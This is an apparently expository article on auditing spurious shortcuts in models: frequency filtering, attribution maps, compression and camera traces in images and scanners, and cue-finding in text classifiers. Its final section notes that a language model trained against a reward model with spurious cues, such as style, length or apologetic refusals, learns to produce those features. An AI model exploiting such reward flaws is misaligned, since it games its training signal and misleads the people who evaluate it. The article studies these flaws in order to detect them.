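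Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures, which survive in a slightly blurred photograph but not in a line drawing. CCT, which had the most shortcut classes, scored 57.7% on the corrupted photographs, while ResNet-50 scored 48.9%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A model with frequency shortcuts can therefore still do well on a demanding test.

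This evidence compares different classes rather than networks with and without a shortcut, so classes with distinctive textures may be easier to recognise in photographs and harder in drawings for other reasons too. An audit needs a test set in which the suspected texture no longer predicts the label. Adding more photographs of the same kind would make the network look better without showing what it relies on.

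### Low frequencies in textures

A coarser search removes whole bands of frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* applies this method to tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and AI-generated images, where the evidence is mostly fine detail spread over the picture. It uses the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and groups the frequencies into diagonals, ordered from coarse to fine. This takes less computation than testing each frequency and is more precise than dividing the spectrum into a few wide bands.

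The researchers first removed one diagonal at a time from the test pictures and measured how much accuracy a trained network lost. A few of the lowest frequencies accounted for most of the accuracy on the texture tasks, while on CIFAR-10 the contributions were more even. They then trained new networks with low frequencies removed from both the training and the test pictures. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and by up to 40% on pictures with simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. On tissue slides, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.88, close to the 0.90 of a specialised model more than ten times its size.

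The first test probably exaggerates the networks' reliance on the lowest frequency, which is the picture's average brightness, because removing it shifts every pixel at once and gives the network an unfamiliar input. The second test avoids this problem by retraining, and its results are good evidence that low frequencies were reducing accuracy. However, removing them raised accuracy on new pictures from the same source, where a typical spurious feature would still help. The result therefore looks as much like overfitting as like a shortcut.

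Two other datasets, of galaxies and satellite images, fit the usual pattern better. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures by about 1% but raised it on corrupted pictures by 3% to 7%. The researchers do not count these as low-frequency shortcuts, because their definition requires that removing the frequencies improve accuracy on ordinary test pictures. An auditor who adopted that definition could dismiss a cue that works well on ordinary test pictures but fails on other data.

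Lower resolution made the dependence stronger. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy grew from 28% to 47% when the pictures shrank from 224 pixels on a side to 56. The routine step of shrinking pictures to save computing time can therefore change which cues a network uses.

### High frequencies that help or mislead

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, removed high frequencies instead. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained to withstand small adversarial changes, and sorted ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures by which network classified them correctly. The remaining pictures, which both networks got wrong, are not in this table:

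| Set | Standard network | Robust network | Pictures | Standard network's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 85.1% (cut-off 50) |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 23.7% (cut-off 30) |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 31.8% (cut-off 50) |

The cut-off is the highest frequency the filter keeps, so a cut-off of 30 removes more than a cut-off of 50. The gap between 23.7% and 85.1% therefore partly reflects how much each filter removes.

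Some of the pattern also comes from how the sets were made. Before filtering, the standard network's accuracy is by definition 100% on the spurious set and 0% on the jammed set, so any disturbance can only lower the first and raise the second. Many of these pictures are probably borderline cases, where almost any change to the picture would change the network's answer. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the jammed set, while about as many others joined it. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that misleading features are a property of the model and data together, and that small changes redistribute them, but borderline pictures would behave in much the same way. A placebo filter that removes an equally strong band at other frequencies would show how much of the effect is specific to high frequencies.

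Their best evidence comes from grafting. They combined the low frequencies of a common picture with the high frequencies of a jammed one:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{common}}) + (1 - M) \odot \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{jammed}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and the mask $M$ is 1 at low frequencies and 0 at high ones. The network gave the hybrid the jammed picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Putting a jammed picture back together from its own two parts preserved the mistake in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure itself was not to blame. The high frequencies evidently mislead the network only in combination with the picture they came from.

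Other high-frequency cues work by themselves. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) studies a network that identifies which image generator produced a picture. Grafting a generated picture's high frequencies onto a real photograph, or even onto a plain grey field, transferred the generator's fingerprint. Scrambling the fingerprint's arrangement weakened the effect but did not remove it. Grafting is thus a good way to add a suspected cue to pictures that lack it, but a cue that has no effect when grafted may still work in its original setting.

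### Comparing two kinds of image of the same tissue

The results of filtering are easier to interpret with a comparison. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in ordinary colour after staining and in infrared at ten wavelengths that reflect the tissue's chemistry. They trained networks to find tumours in each type of image. The infrared images contain more information, yet the networks trained on them were less accurate on new patients (76.4%, compared with 83.9% for stained tissue).

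To find out why, they altered the test images in 22 ways and measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities changed. Seven of the alterations each removed a band of spatial frequencies. The other fifteen disturbed colour by changing the channels' values, texture by blurring the image, or shape by shuffling its pieces, at five strengths each.

| Share of the total response | Stained tissue | Infrared |
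|---|---|---|
| Finest detail (above 56 cycles per image) | 51% | Minimal |
| Coarsest variation (below 3.5 cycles per image) | Moderate | Over 70% |
| Colour (for infrared, the balance of wavelengths) | Over 20% | 79% |
| Texture | Over 20% | 1% |
| Shape | Over 20% | 20% |

The shares for the frequency bands and the three visual cues have separate totals. Removing a band takes more out of images that have more content in that band, so these shares don't measure reliance alone. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Oh and colleagues reduced each infrared image to its ten average values, which removed all spatial detail, and trained new networks. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points, compared with more than 20 points for stained tissue. The original infrared networks were acting almost as if they had only each image's average spectrum.

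The infrared images already contained the missing detail, but converting them into imitation stained images made it easier for a classifier to learn from. A tumour classifier trained on the converted images, which a second network produced, reached 83.2%.

### Attribution maps in other representations

Filtering needs many runs of a network, and sometimes new training. An attribution map can provide candidates more cheaply if it scores frequencies instead of pixels. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, do this by attaching an extra layer to the front of a trained network. The layer takes in a spectrum and converts it back to the original signal, so the network's output stays the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation then goes one step further back than usual, from the signal to its frequencies. If $x_n$ is the signal's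 value at point $n$ and $R_n$ is its relevance, the relevance of frequency $k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{|F(k)|}{N} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n},$$

where $|F(k)|$ and $\varphi_k$ are the size and angle of the Fourier coefficient.

If a model receives the row of pixels 3, 1, 7, 5 and computes 3 − 1 + 7 − 5 = 4, the relevances of the pixels are 3, −1, 7 and −5, which suggests that the third pixel matters most. The relevances in the frequency spectrum are much closer to what the model does. There, the wave that repeats twice across the row has the whole relevance of 4, and the average brightness and the other wave have zero.

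Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on recordings of spoken digits. They added noise to every "zero" in the training data. The trained network classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. In the time domain, the relevance was spread fairly evenly across the recording, and the only visible clue was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, it was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

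Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that classified heartbeats and found that the signal's average value was the most relevant component in 44.3% of recordings. They call this a Clever Hans strategy because cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the beat. The relevance scores aren't enough to support that conclusion. The formula multiplies by the strength of each component, so a component can score high partly because it is large. Supporting the conclusion requires raising or lowering the whole signal by a constant, which would show how much the network depends on its average.

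Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend the idea to any transformation $T$ that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. They start from integrated gradients, which moves from a neutral baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up each feature's effect along the way. With $z = T(x)$ for the transformed input and $\hat{z}$ for the transformed baseline, the attribution for a real-valued component is

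$$(z_i - \hat{z}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\hat{z} + t(z - \hat{z})}\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline is the input with one suspected component filtered out, the total measures the effect of that component alone. The method requires an invertible transform, so it does not work with a brightness histogram.

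Fourier attribution shows which frequencies matter but not where in the picture they matter. Wavelets, which are short ripples of various widths, keep some information about both frequency and position. With the simplest kind, the row 3, 1, 7, 5 becomes an overall average of 4, a coarse difference between the right and left halves (averages of 6 and 2), and two fine differences, one inside each half. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) map the importance of these values by computing a network's gradient with respect to them. If only the fine difference on the left affected the model, the map would show it. Adding up the importance at each scale, they found that a standard ResNet relied more on fine detail than adversarially trained ones did. This agrees with earlier filtering experiments, but the wavelet method needs no filtering.

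A stripe across the whole picture would be spread over many wavelets, one for each place, and might look unimportant in each, but the total importance at its scale would still reveal it. A small source tag would be easier to find with wavelets than with the Fourier transform, so both maps are worth computing.

### A spurious feature or a texture

None of these methods can determine whether the frequencies they find are spurious. HFSS doesn't distinguish a zebra's stripes from stripes added by a camera, because both are small sets of frequencies that are enough to recognise a class. But stripes are part of what makes an animal a zebra, so a network that uses them to recognise zebras isn't relying on a spurious feature.

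A cue becomes a problem when the network uses little else. In the 2023 experiments, a network confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. Wang and colleagues also tested it on drawings, toys and other renditions of horses, counting "zebra" as the correct answer because the two animals have the same shape. It was correct on only 3% of them, compared with an average of 37% across the ten classes. They interpret this as a failure to learn shape, though not responding to horses is desirable in a zebra detector.

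An auditor can test whether the network relies on an object's texture or on an unrelated cue by applying the frequency mask to background pictures that don't contain the object. If the network still predicts the object's class, its texture cannot be the reason. Real pictures of empty scenes work better than pictures with the object painted over, because the sharp edges of a painted patch add frequencies of their own.

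Sometimes the cue is partly legitimate, and removing it would do harm. The average infrared spectrum reflects tissue chemistry and predicted tumours in new patients fairly well, but it was so easy to learn that the networks used nothing else. Oh and colleagues tried many standard remedies, including some that discourage reliance on simple cues, but the best raised accuracy only from 76.4% to 80.4%. Combining the infrared images with the imitation stained ones raised it to 84.7%, because this kept the chemical information and made the shapes easier for the network to learn.

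## Testing for traces of cameras, compression and scanners

Many spurious frequencies come from equipment and software. Cameras, scanners and file formats leave traces in every picture made or saved with them, usually too faint for people to see, and a model can use these traces as cues if they differ between classes. Such cues are easier to test than most because an auditor who knows that a processing step took place can repeat it on other pictures and see how the model responds, without knowing what the trace looks like.

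JPEG compression is a good example. The software divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 waves, and rounds the strength $c$ of each wave to a multiple of some step $q$:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q).$$

With a step of 10, strengths of 33 and 37 round to 30 and 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps. Many files also store colour at half the width and height of the brightness (chroma subsampling). At high quality, the compressed image looks the same as the original. But a histogram of one wave's strength across all the blocks has spikes at multiples of 10 with gaps between them, whereas the histogram for an uncompressed photograph is smooth.

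### Predicting the processing from the embedding

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into embeddings for other tasks. Their first measure, metadata prediction, is the accuracy of a linear probe that uses a picture's embedding to predict how the picture was taken or processed.

To test for traces of processing, they gave each ImageNet picture a random setting, so its content could not help the probe. The options were six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling), three degrees of sharpening and three sizes (half, original and double). With the best encoders, the probe exceeded 80% accuracy on all three, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Encoders typically resize every picture to a standard size first, so these traces survive resizing,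 as the trace of image size did in the skin-lesion audit.

Researchers can't randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so a probe might predict the equipment from the subject. For example, people often photograph birds with long lenses, so a bird could reveal the lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs with camera records from Flickr and masked the central 95% of each one, leaving a border that revealed little about the subject. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time. Probes predicted the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy for every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, as CLIP is, and with more than 30% accuracy for some.

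### Measuring how much the trace distracts the model

To measure how much a trace influences decisions, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture by a vote among the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to its own. They varied which stored pictures had been processed in the same way as the test picture.

Suppose the best correct match has a similarity of 0.70 to the test picture, the best wrong match has 0.60, and shared processing adds 0.15:

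| Stored pictures with the test picture's processing | Correct match | Wrong match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.75 | Right |
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | Right |
| Only those of the correct class | 0.85 | 0.60 | Right |
| Only those of other classes | 0.70 | 0.75 | Wrong |

The usual robustness test compares the first two rows. It would find nothing here, because the change in processing lowers both similarities equally. In the experiments too, accuracy in the second arrangement was typically only slightly below the first, while the last two arrangements changed it substantially for some encoders. JPEG had the largest effect. Semantic distraction is the difference between the last two:

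$$\Delta = |A_{\text{correct share}} - A_{\text{wrong share}}|,$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy when that group of stored pictures shares the test picture's processing. The two arrangements are extreme, since a real collection would seldom separate so neatly. The score measures how far the trace can affect decisions, not how often it does.

To test for traces of cameras, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its match among photographs of other subjects. One encoder was nearly perfect when those photographs came from the same type of camera as the match, but scored below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph. However, smartphones and older cameras differ in ways that people can see, such as colour and sharpness, so this test does not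 isolate an invisible trace.

### Tying compression to the classes

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated where this sensitivity comes from. Their hypothesis was that processing and cameras already correlate with content in the training data, so networks learn the traces as shortcuts. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which compares a table of counts with what the counts would be if the two properties were unrelated. For $n$ pictures and a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns,

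$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

$V$ ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). In the earlier set of 50 horses and 50 cars, 45 horses and 5 cars had a source tag. If tags were unrelated to the label, we would expect 25 pictures in each of the four combinations of label and tag. The actual counts are 45, 5, 5 and 45, so each differs from the expected count by 20. This gives $\chi^2 = 4 \times 20^2/25 = 64$ and $V = \sqrt{64/100} = 0.8$.

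In ImageNet, V between JPEG settings and the 1,000 classes was 0.047. In a larger version with about 21,000 classes, it was 0.067, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to processing. Both values are small and partly due to chance. When two properties are unrelated, V is typically about $\sqrt{(m-1)/n}$, where $m$ is the larger number of categories and $n$ is the number of pictures. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, this is 0.028. The two versions also differ in size and in how finely they divide the classes, so the comparison is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

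The controlled experiment is much stronger. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings, using 11 quality levels between 75 and 95, each with and without chroma subsampling. They assigned one setting at random to each ImageNet class, then recompressed every training picture with its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. V was then roughly equal to $p$. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the setting alone could not identify a class even at $p = 1$.

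They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data. As $p$ rose, the probe predicted JPEG settings more accurately and semantic distraction increased. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed when the tie was weak but fell when it was strong. But accuracy rose on test pictures with the same tie as the training data, so a test set from the same source would have hidden the problem. Tying the classes to 13 degrees of resizing gave similar results, as did using vision transformers.

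At $p = 0$, the probe's accuracy was close to chance and lower than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original data contain such correlations, but recompressing pictures at random may also have taught the network to ignore compression. Their explanation is also less certain because networks trained on generated pictures, which all had the same high-quality compression, were about as sensitive to JPEG and resizing as those trained on real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that image generators reproduce the traces in their own training data. Alternatively, networks may retain some low-level detail even when it has no link to the classes. Training on real photographs that had all gone through the same camera and software would help decide between these explanations.

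### Camera settings and captions

The same researchers used Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, to study camera settings. About 40 million of the pictures have records of these settings. They automatically sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, and some topics were clearly associated with particular settings. For example, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

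Stojnić and colleagues drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, in which the link between topics and camera settings had a V of 0.255. The second included only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. The third evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. Networks trained on the subset with the strongest link were consistently the most affected by the type of camera, and those trained on the subset with the weakest link tended to be the least affected. The order was reversed for object recognition. The results for metadata prediction were less conclusive.

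Changing the link between topics and cameras also changed the mix of pictures, which may account for some of the difference in object recognition. Some of these cues are also easy to see, such as the flattened perspective from a long lens and the blurred background from a wide aperture.

### Why one trace can affect others

Tying the classes to JPEG settings alone also made networks more sensitive to resizing, and it made the camera's manufacturer and aperture easier to predict from their embeddings. Probes at different depths suggest that this happened because the networks learned to preserve fine detail in general. The early layers of every ResNet-50 tested encoded the processing well. The deeper layers gradually discarded this information in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept it, including the information about resizing, in the one trained with a strong JPEG tie.

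Repairs spread in the same way. Stojnić and colleagues tried two. One was to train with random changes of colour, blur and conversion to greyscale. The other left the trained network alone and added a linear layer to its output. A classifier learned to predict the JPEG setting from the new layer's output, then the layer learned to make that classifier's predictions uninformative while staying close to the original embedding, and the two steps alternated. Only JPEG settings guided the layer. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for distraction:

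| Measure | No repair | Random changes | Added layer | Both | If there were no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the JPEG setting | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 16.7 |
| Predicting the resizing | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Predicting the camera make | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
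| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Recognising objects | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 | – |

The layer reduced the distraction caused by resizing and cameras, although its training involved neither. Even a linear probe could still decode all the traces afterwards.

Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that reducing reliance on one shortcut amplifies another. I think the two results are compatible. A background and a fire hydrant have little in common, so a network can ignore one and still use the other, whereas JPEG compression and resizing both alter fine detail, so a network that stops preserving it loses access to both. Stojnić and colleagues did not test whether their repairs increased reliance on backgrounds or other visible cues, so an auditor should check reliance on those cues again after repairing a pixel-level trace.

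### Detectors of generated images

Low-level traces are irrelevant to most tasks, but a detector of AI-generated images has to look for faint traces left by the generator, and compression leaves faint traces too. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that several common datasets, including GenImage, stored real photographs as JPEG files and generated pictures as lossless PNG files. GenImage's real photographs come from ImageNet.

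Detectors trained on GenImage tended to classify generated pictures as real after compression. Compression may have erased the generator's traces, so this result alone does not establish a shortcut. Grommelt and colleagues therefore compressed real photographs that had never been compressed. One detector correctly classified 80.5% of them when they were saved as PNG files, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator's traces, so the detector must have used compression as a sign that a picture was real.

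They then trained new detectors on real and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the matched training set was less than a quarter as large. Compressing all the pictures at random during training would have been less effective, because the real ones would have been compressed twice and the generated ones once.

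Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turn this kind of test into a score. If $C(x)$ is the detector's estimate that picture $x$ is generated, and $T_l$ is a processing step at level $l$, the score shift is

$$\Delta_{T_l}(x) = C(T_l(x)) - C(x).$$

They average the shift over real pictures and over generated ones, add the two averages, and take the size of the sum. Averaging this over all levels gives the aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS), which runs from 0 to 2. The idea is that lost evidence should move real and generated pictures towards 0.5 from opposite sides, so the shifts cancel, while a shortcut moves both in the same direction. They checked this with a planted JPEG cue:

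| Training pictures | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real ones compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated ones compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The last two detectors err in opposite directions, but a test that compressed both classes equally and measured only accuracy would have given similar results for them. Each of six published detectors was biased by at least one of the kinds of processing tested. Compression moved one detector's scores towards "real" while its average accuracy improved on one pair of datasets.

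A detector can also have a high ATS without using a shortcut. Suppose it gives 1 to pictures with a generator's traces and 0 to everything else. If compression erases the traces, generated pictures fall from 1 to 0 and real ones stay at 0, which gives an ATS of 1. The separate averages for real and generated pictures are more informative. Damaging the evidence should not make a detector more confident in the right answer, so it is a clearer sign of a shortcut if real photographs score closer to "real" after compression, as they did in Grommelt and colleagues' test.

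Detectors do not always use a difference between the files as a shortcut. In Chameleon, a benchmark of pictures from the web, image width alone can separate real pictures from generated ones. But *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that this difference accounted for at most 4 points in the scores of detectors that resize or crop their inputs first.

### Medical scanners and surgical equipment

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners of the same model, which differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors. Two of the scanners had supplied images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs.

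The researchers corrected the images in five steps, including filling in for broken sensors and reducing a ring-shaped noise pattern. This made the visible differences smaller, but a network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. From patches covering about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. Similarly, networks could still detect hospital signatures in tissue slides after visible differences were removed.

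To test whether networks rely on scanner traces, Bender and colleagues trained them to detect the disease and varied its link to the scanner. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which for two yes-or-no properties is Cramér's V with a plus or minus sign. Networks trained with a phi of −0.5 did well when the test data had the same link, but their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. Bias was already evident at a strength of 0.25, which a small study could reach by accident. With equal groups, this means that 62.5% of the people on one scanner and 37.5% on the other have the disease. The disease was much harder to recognise (an AUC of about 0.77) than the scanner, which probably made the networks more likely to learn the shortcut.

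Training on data with no link removed the bias, although the networks' early layers still encoded the scanner. The two scanners were different versions of the same model, one with European certification and one without, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

Equipment can also leave cues that are visible without transforming the image. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that mark where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments and light in the safe area, so the position of either predicts the label. When the researchers simulated extra light inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Training with randomly placed light reduced this to 1.5%.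 Accuracy on the test set barely changed, because surgeons had also pointed the light at the safe area in the test data.

### A procedure to copy

1. List every step between the scene and the network, including the device, export software, compression and resizing. Read the file headers as well. In one set of real and generated faces, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that the JPEG header alone separated the classes.
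2. Compute Cramér's V between each recorded setting and the label. Shuffle the labels and compute it again to see how much arises by chance.
3. Take held-out pictures with as little previous processing as possible, and make copies that differ in one step. The settings that Ramos and colleagues used are a reasonable start: JPEG quality 75, 85 and 95, with and without chroma subsampling, and half and double size. Apply them before the model's own preprocessing.
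4. Run the unchanged model on all the copies and record the average shift in its scores for each class separately. If every class shifts towards the same label, suspect a shortcut, especially where the shift makes correct answers more confident.
5. For an encoder, compute the embedding of every copy once. Then measure semantic distraction by choosing which copies of the stored pictures to compare with each test picture.
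6. For a camera or scanner, whose effects are hard to imitate, image the same objects or people on two devices. If that is impossible, test the model on a device that supplied no training data.
7. If the model relies on a trace, give all classes the same processing history and retrain. Repeat the tests for the other traces and for the visible cues.

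## Hidden cues in text and language models

Like pictures, text carries traces of the people and software that produced it, but it has no single equivalent of the Fourier spectrum, so an auditor has to choose among transformations that each keep some kinds of information and discard others. Suppose the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence is "A woman is playing a guitar in the park." and the second is "Nobody is playing music."

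| Transformation | What remains | Cues that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first sentence | Nobody is playing music. | The wording of the second sentence |
| Shuffle the words | music is nobody playing (and the same for the first sentence) | Which words occur, but not their order |
| Paraphrase | There is no music. | The meaning, in new wording |
| Translate | Niemand macht Musik. | The meaning, without English spelling or idiom |
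| Keep only the length | 9 words and 4 words | How much the author wrote |
| Keep only the punctuation | Two full stops | The author's habits of punctuation |

The auditor then trains a new classifier on the transformed text. If the classifier does better than chance when too little of the original text remains to do the task, the data contain a spurious feature.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but gave them only the second sentence. Researchers call a model given only part of the input a partial-input baseline. The task should require both sentences, yet these models did much better than guessing. Crowd workers had written many of the second sentences to fit a given label, and they often used a negation when asked for a contradiction, so negation was a cue to the label.

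A partial-input baseline can show that a model is able to find a cue in part of the input, but not that a model given the whole input relies on that cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that models given the whole input can ignore the context but don't. Even if the baseline does no better than chance, the data may still contain a cue that depends on both sentences.

### Measuring a cue in bits

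Accuracy shows whether a transformed text still predicts the label. Usable information, the reduction in a model family's loss that the input makes possible, puts different transformations on one scale. In 2022, Ethayarajh and colleagues extended it to single examples. Pointwise V-information is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g$ is a model trained without any input, $g'$ is a model trained with the input, and each expression in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. The average over the whole distribution is the usable information.

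With three equally common labels, $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3, so the first term is 1.58 bits. Suppose a model trained on full pairs gives "contradicts" a probability of 0.9 for the guitar pair, a model trained on second sentences gives it 0.7, and a model trained on lengths gives it 0.4. The scores are 1.43, 1.07 and 0.26 bits. For this pair, the second sentence alone provides about three quarters as many bits as the full pair.

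Frey and Ethayarajh isolate an attribute by comparing $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\tau(X) \to Y)$ across transformations $\tau$, with the same model family and labels. For example, the difference between ordinary and shuffled text measures how much word order adds. The attributes' contributions need not sum to the total, because two attributes may carry the same information or be informative only in combination.

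Scores for single examples help in building a test set. If the second sentence is misleading and the model that sees only that sentence gives the correct label a probability of just 0.1, the sentence's score is −1.74 bits. Pairs with a negative score for the second sentence and a high score for the full pair are exceptions to the cue that a model can still classify correctly. A classifier that fails mainly on these pairs is probably relying on the cue.

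### From a pattern in the data to a shortcut in the model

An auditor who chooses the transformations by hand will test only the attributes that come to mind. *UNMASK* has a language model propose the cues instead:

1. Show the language model 5,000 training examples, in batches and without labels, and ask for recurring surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
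2. Repair faulty code and merge patterns that largely duplicate each other.
3. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, correcting for the number of tests.
4. Check the classifier's errors on examples where the pattern misleads, as described earlier.
5. Have a language model edit examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code checks the pattern, and another language model checks the label.
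6. Measure how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the pattern's label.

On MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, 625 candidates shrank to 172 distinct patterns and then to the 10 best. The edits confirmed reliance on 9 of them in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa, two widely used text classifiers. These are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Change after the edit, in points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
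|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

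The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. For negation, 53% of pairs with the pattern are contradictions, compared with about 28% of pairs without it.

*UNMASK* treats the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data does not always become a shortcut. But the edits for that row changed the probability about as much as the edits for negation did. The pattern in the last row occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

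Some of the measured effects could also come from edits that changed the correct label, as six did in an audit of 100 accepted edits. Errors at this rate could lower the average probability by up to about 6 points in a classifier that ignored the pattern and followed only the meaning, which is close to the smaller effects in the table. For the patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's results are evidence against this explanation. RoBERTa is the more accurate classifier, so it should have followed a changed meaning at least as well, but its probabilities moved by less than 3 points.

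One pattern that both classifiers used is an XOR, which is present when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A partial-input baseline cannot compute this rule, though it is easy to write in one line of code.

As a control, the researchers ran the method on film reviews. It found words such as "stupid" and "superb" with odds ratios of around 5, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed the probabilities by less than 1 point on average. The classifier may still have used these words, because an edit that replaces "superb" with another word of praise leaves similar evidence in the review. The result shows that the classifier did not need any single group of words, which is what an auditor would want from a sentiment classifier.

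The code is also the method's main limit. Topic, style and other properties that nobody can write as a true-or-false rule never become candidates.

### Reward models and AI judges

Text classifiers also help to train language models. A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which one answer is marked as better. A language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, this training will push the language model to produce answers with that feature. AI judges, which are language models that grade answers, carry a similar risk.

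Style is a common spurious cue. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than guessing on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate cues behind one reward model's choices, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The candidates came from explanations of 50 pairs of answers, filtered by counterfactual tests.

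The first three steps of *UNMASK* need no trained model, so they also work on preference data. In the safety questions of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, apologetic refusals predicted the preference label without exception (odds ratio 161). This pattern could be legitimate, since refusing may be the right answer to a dangerous request. In the questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the top ten patterns concerned structure, mainly length and formatting, rather than particular words.

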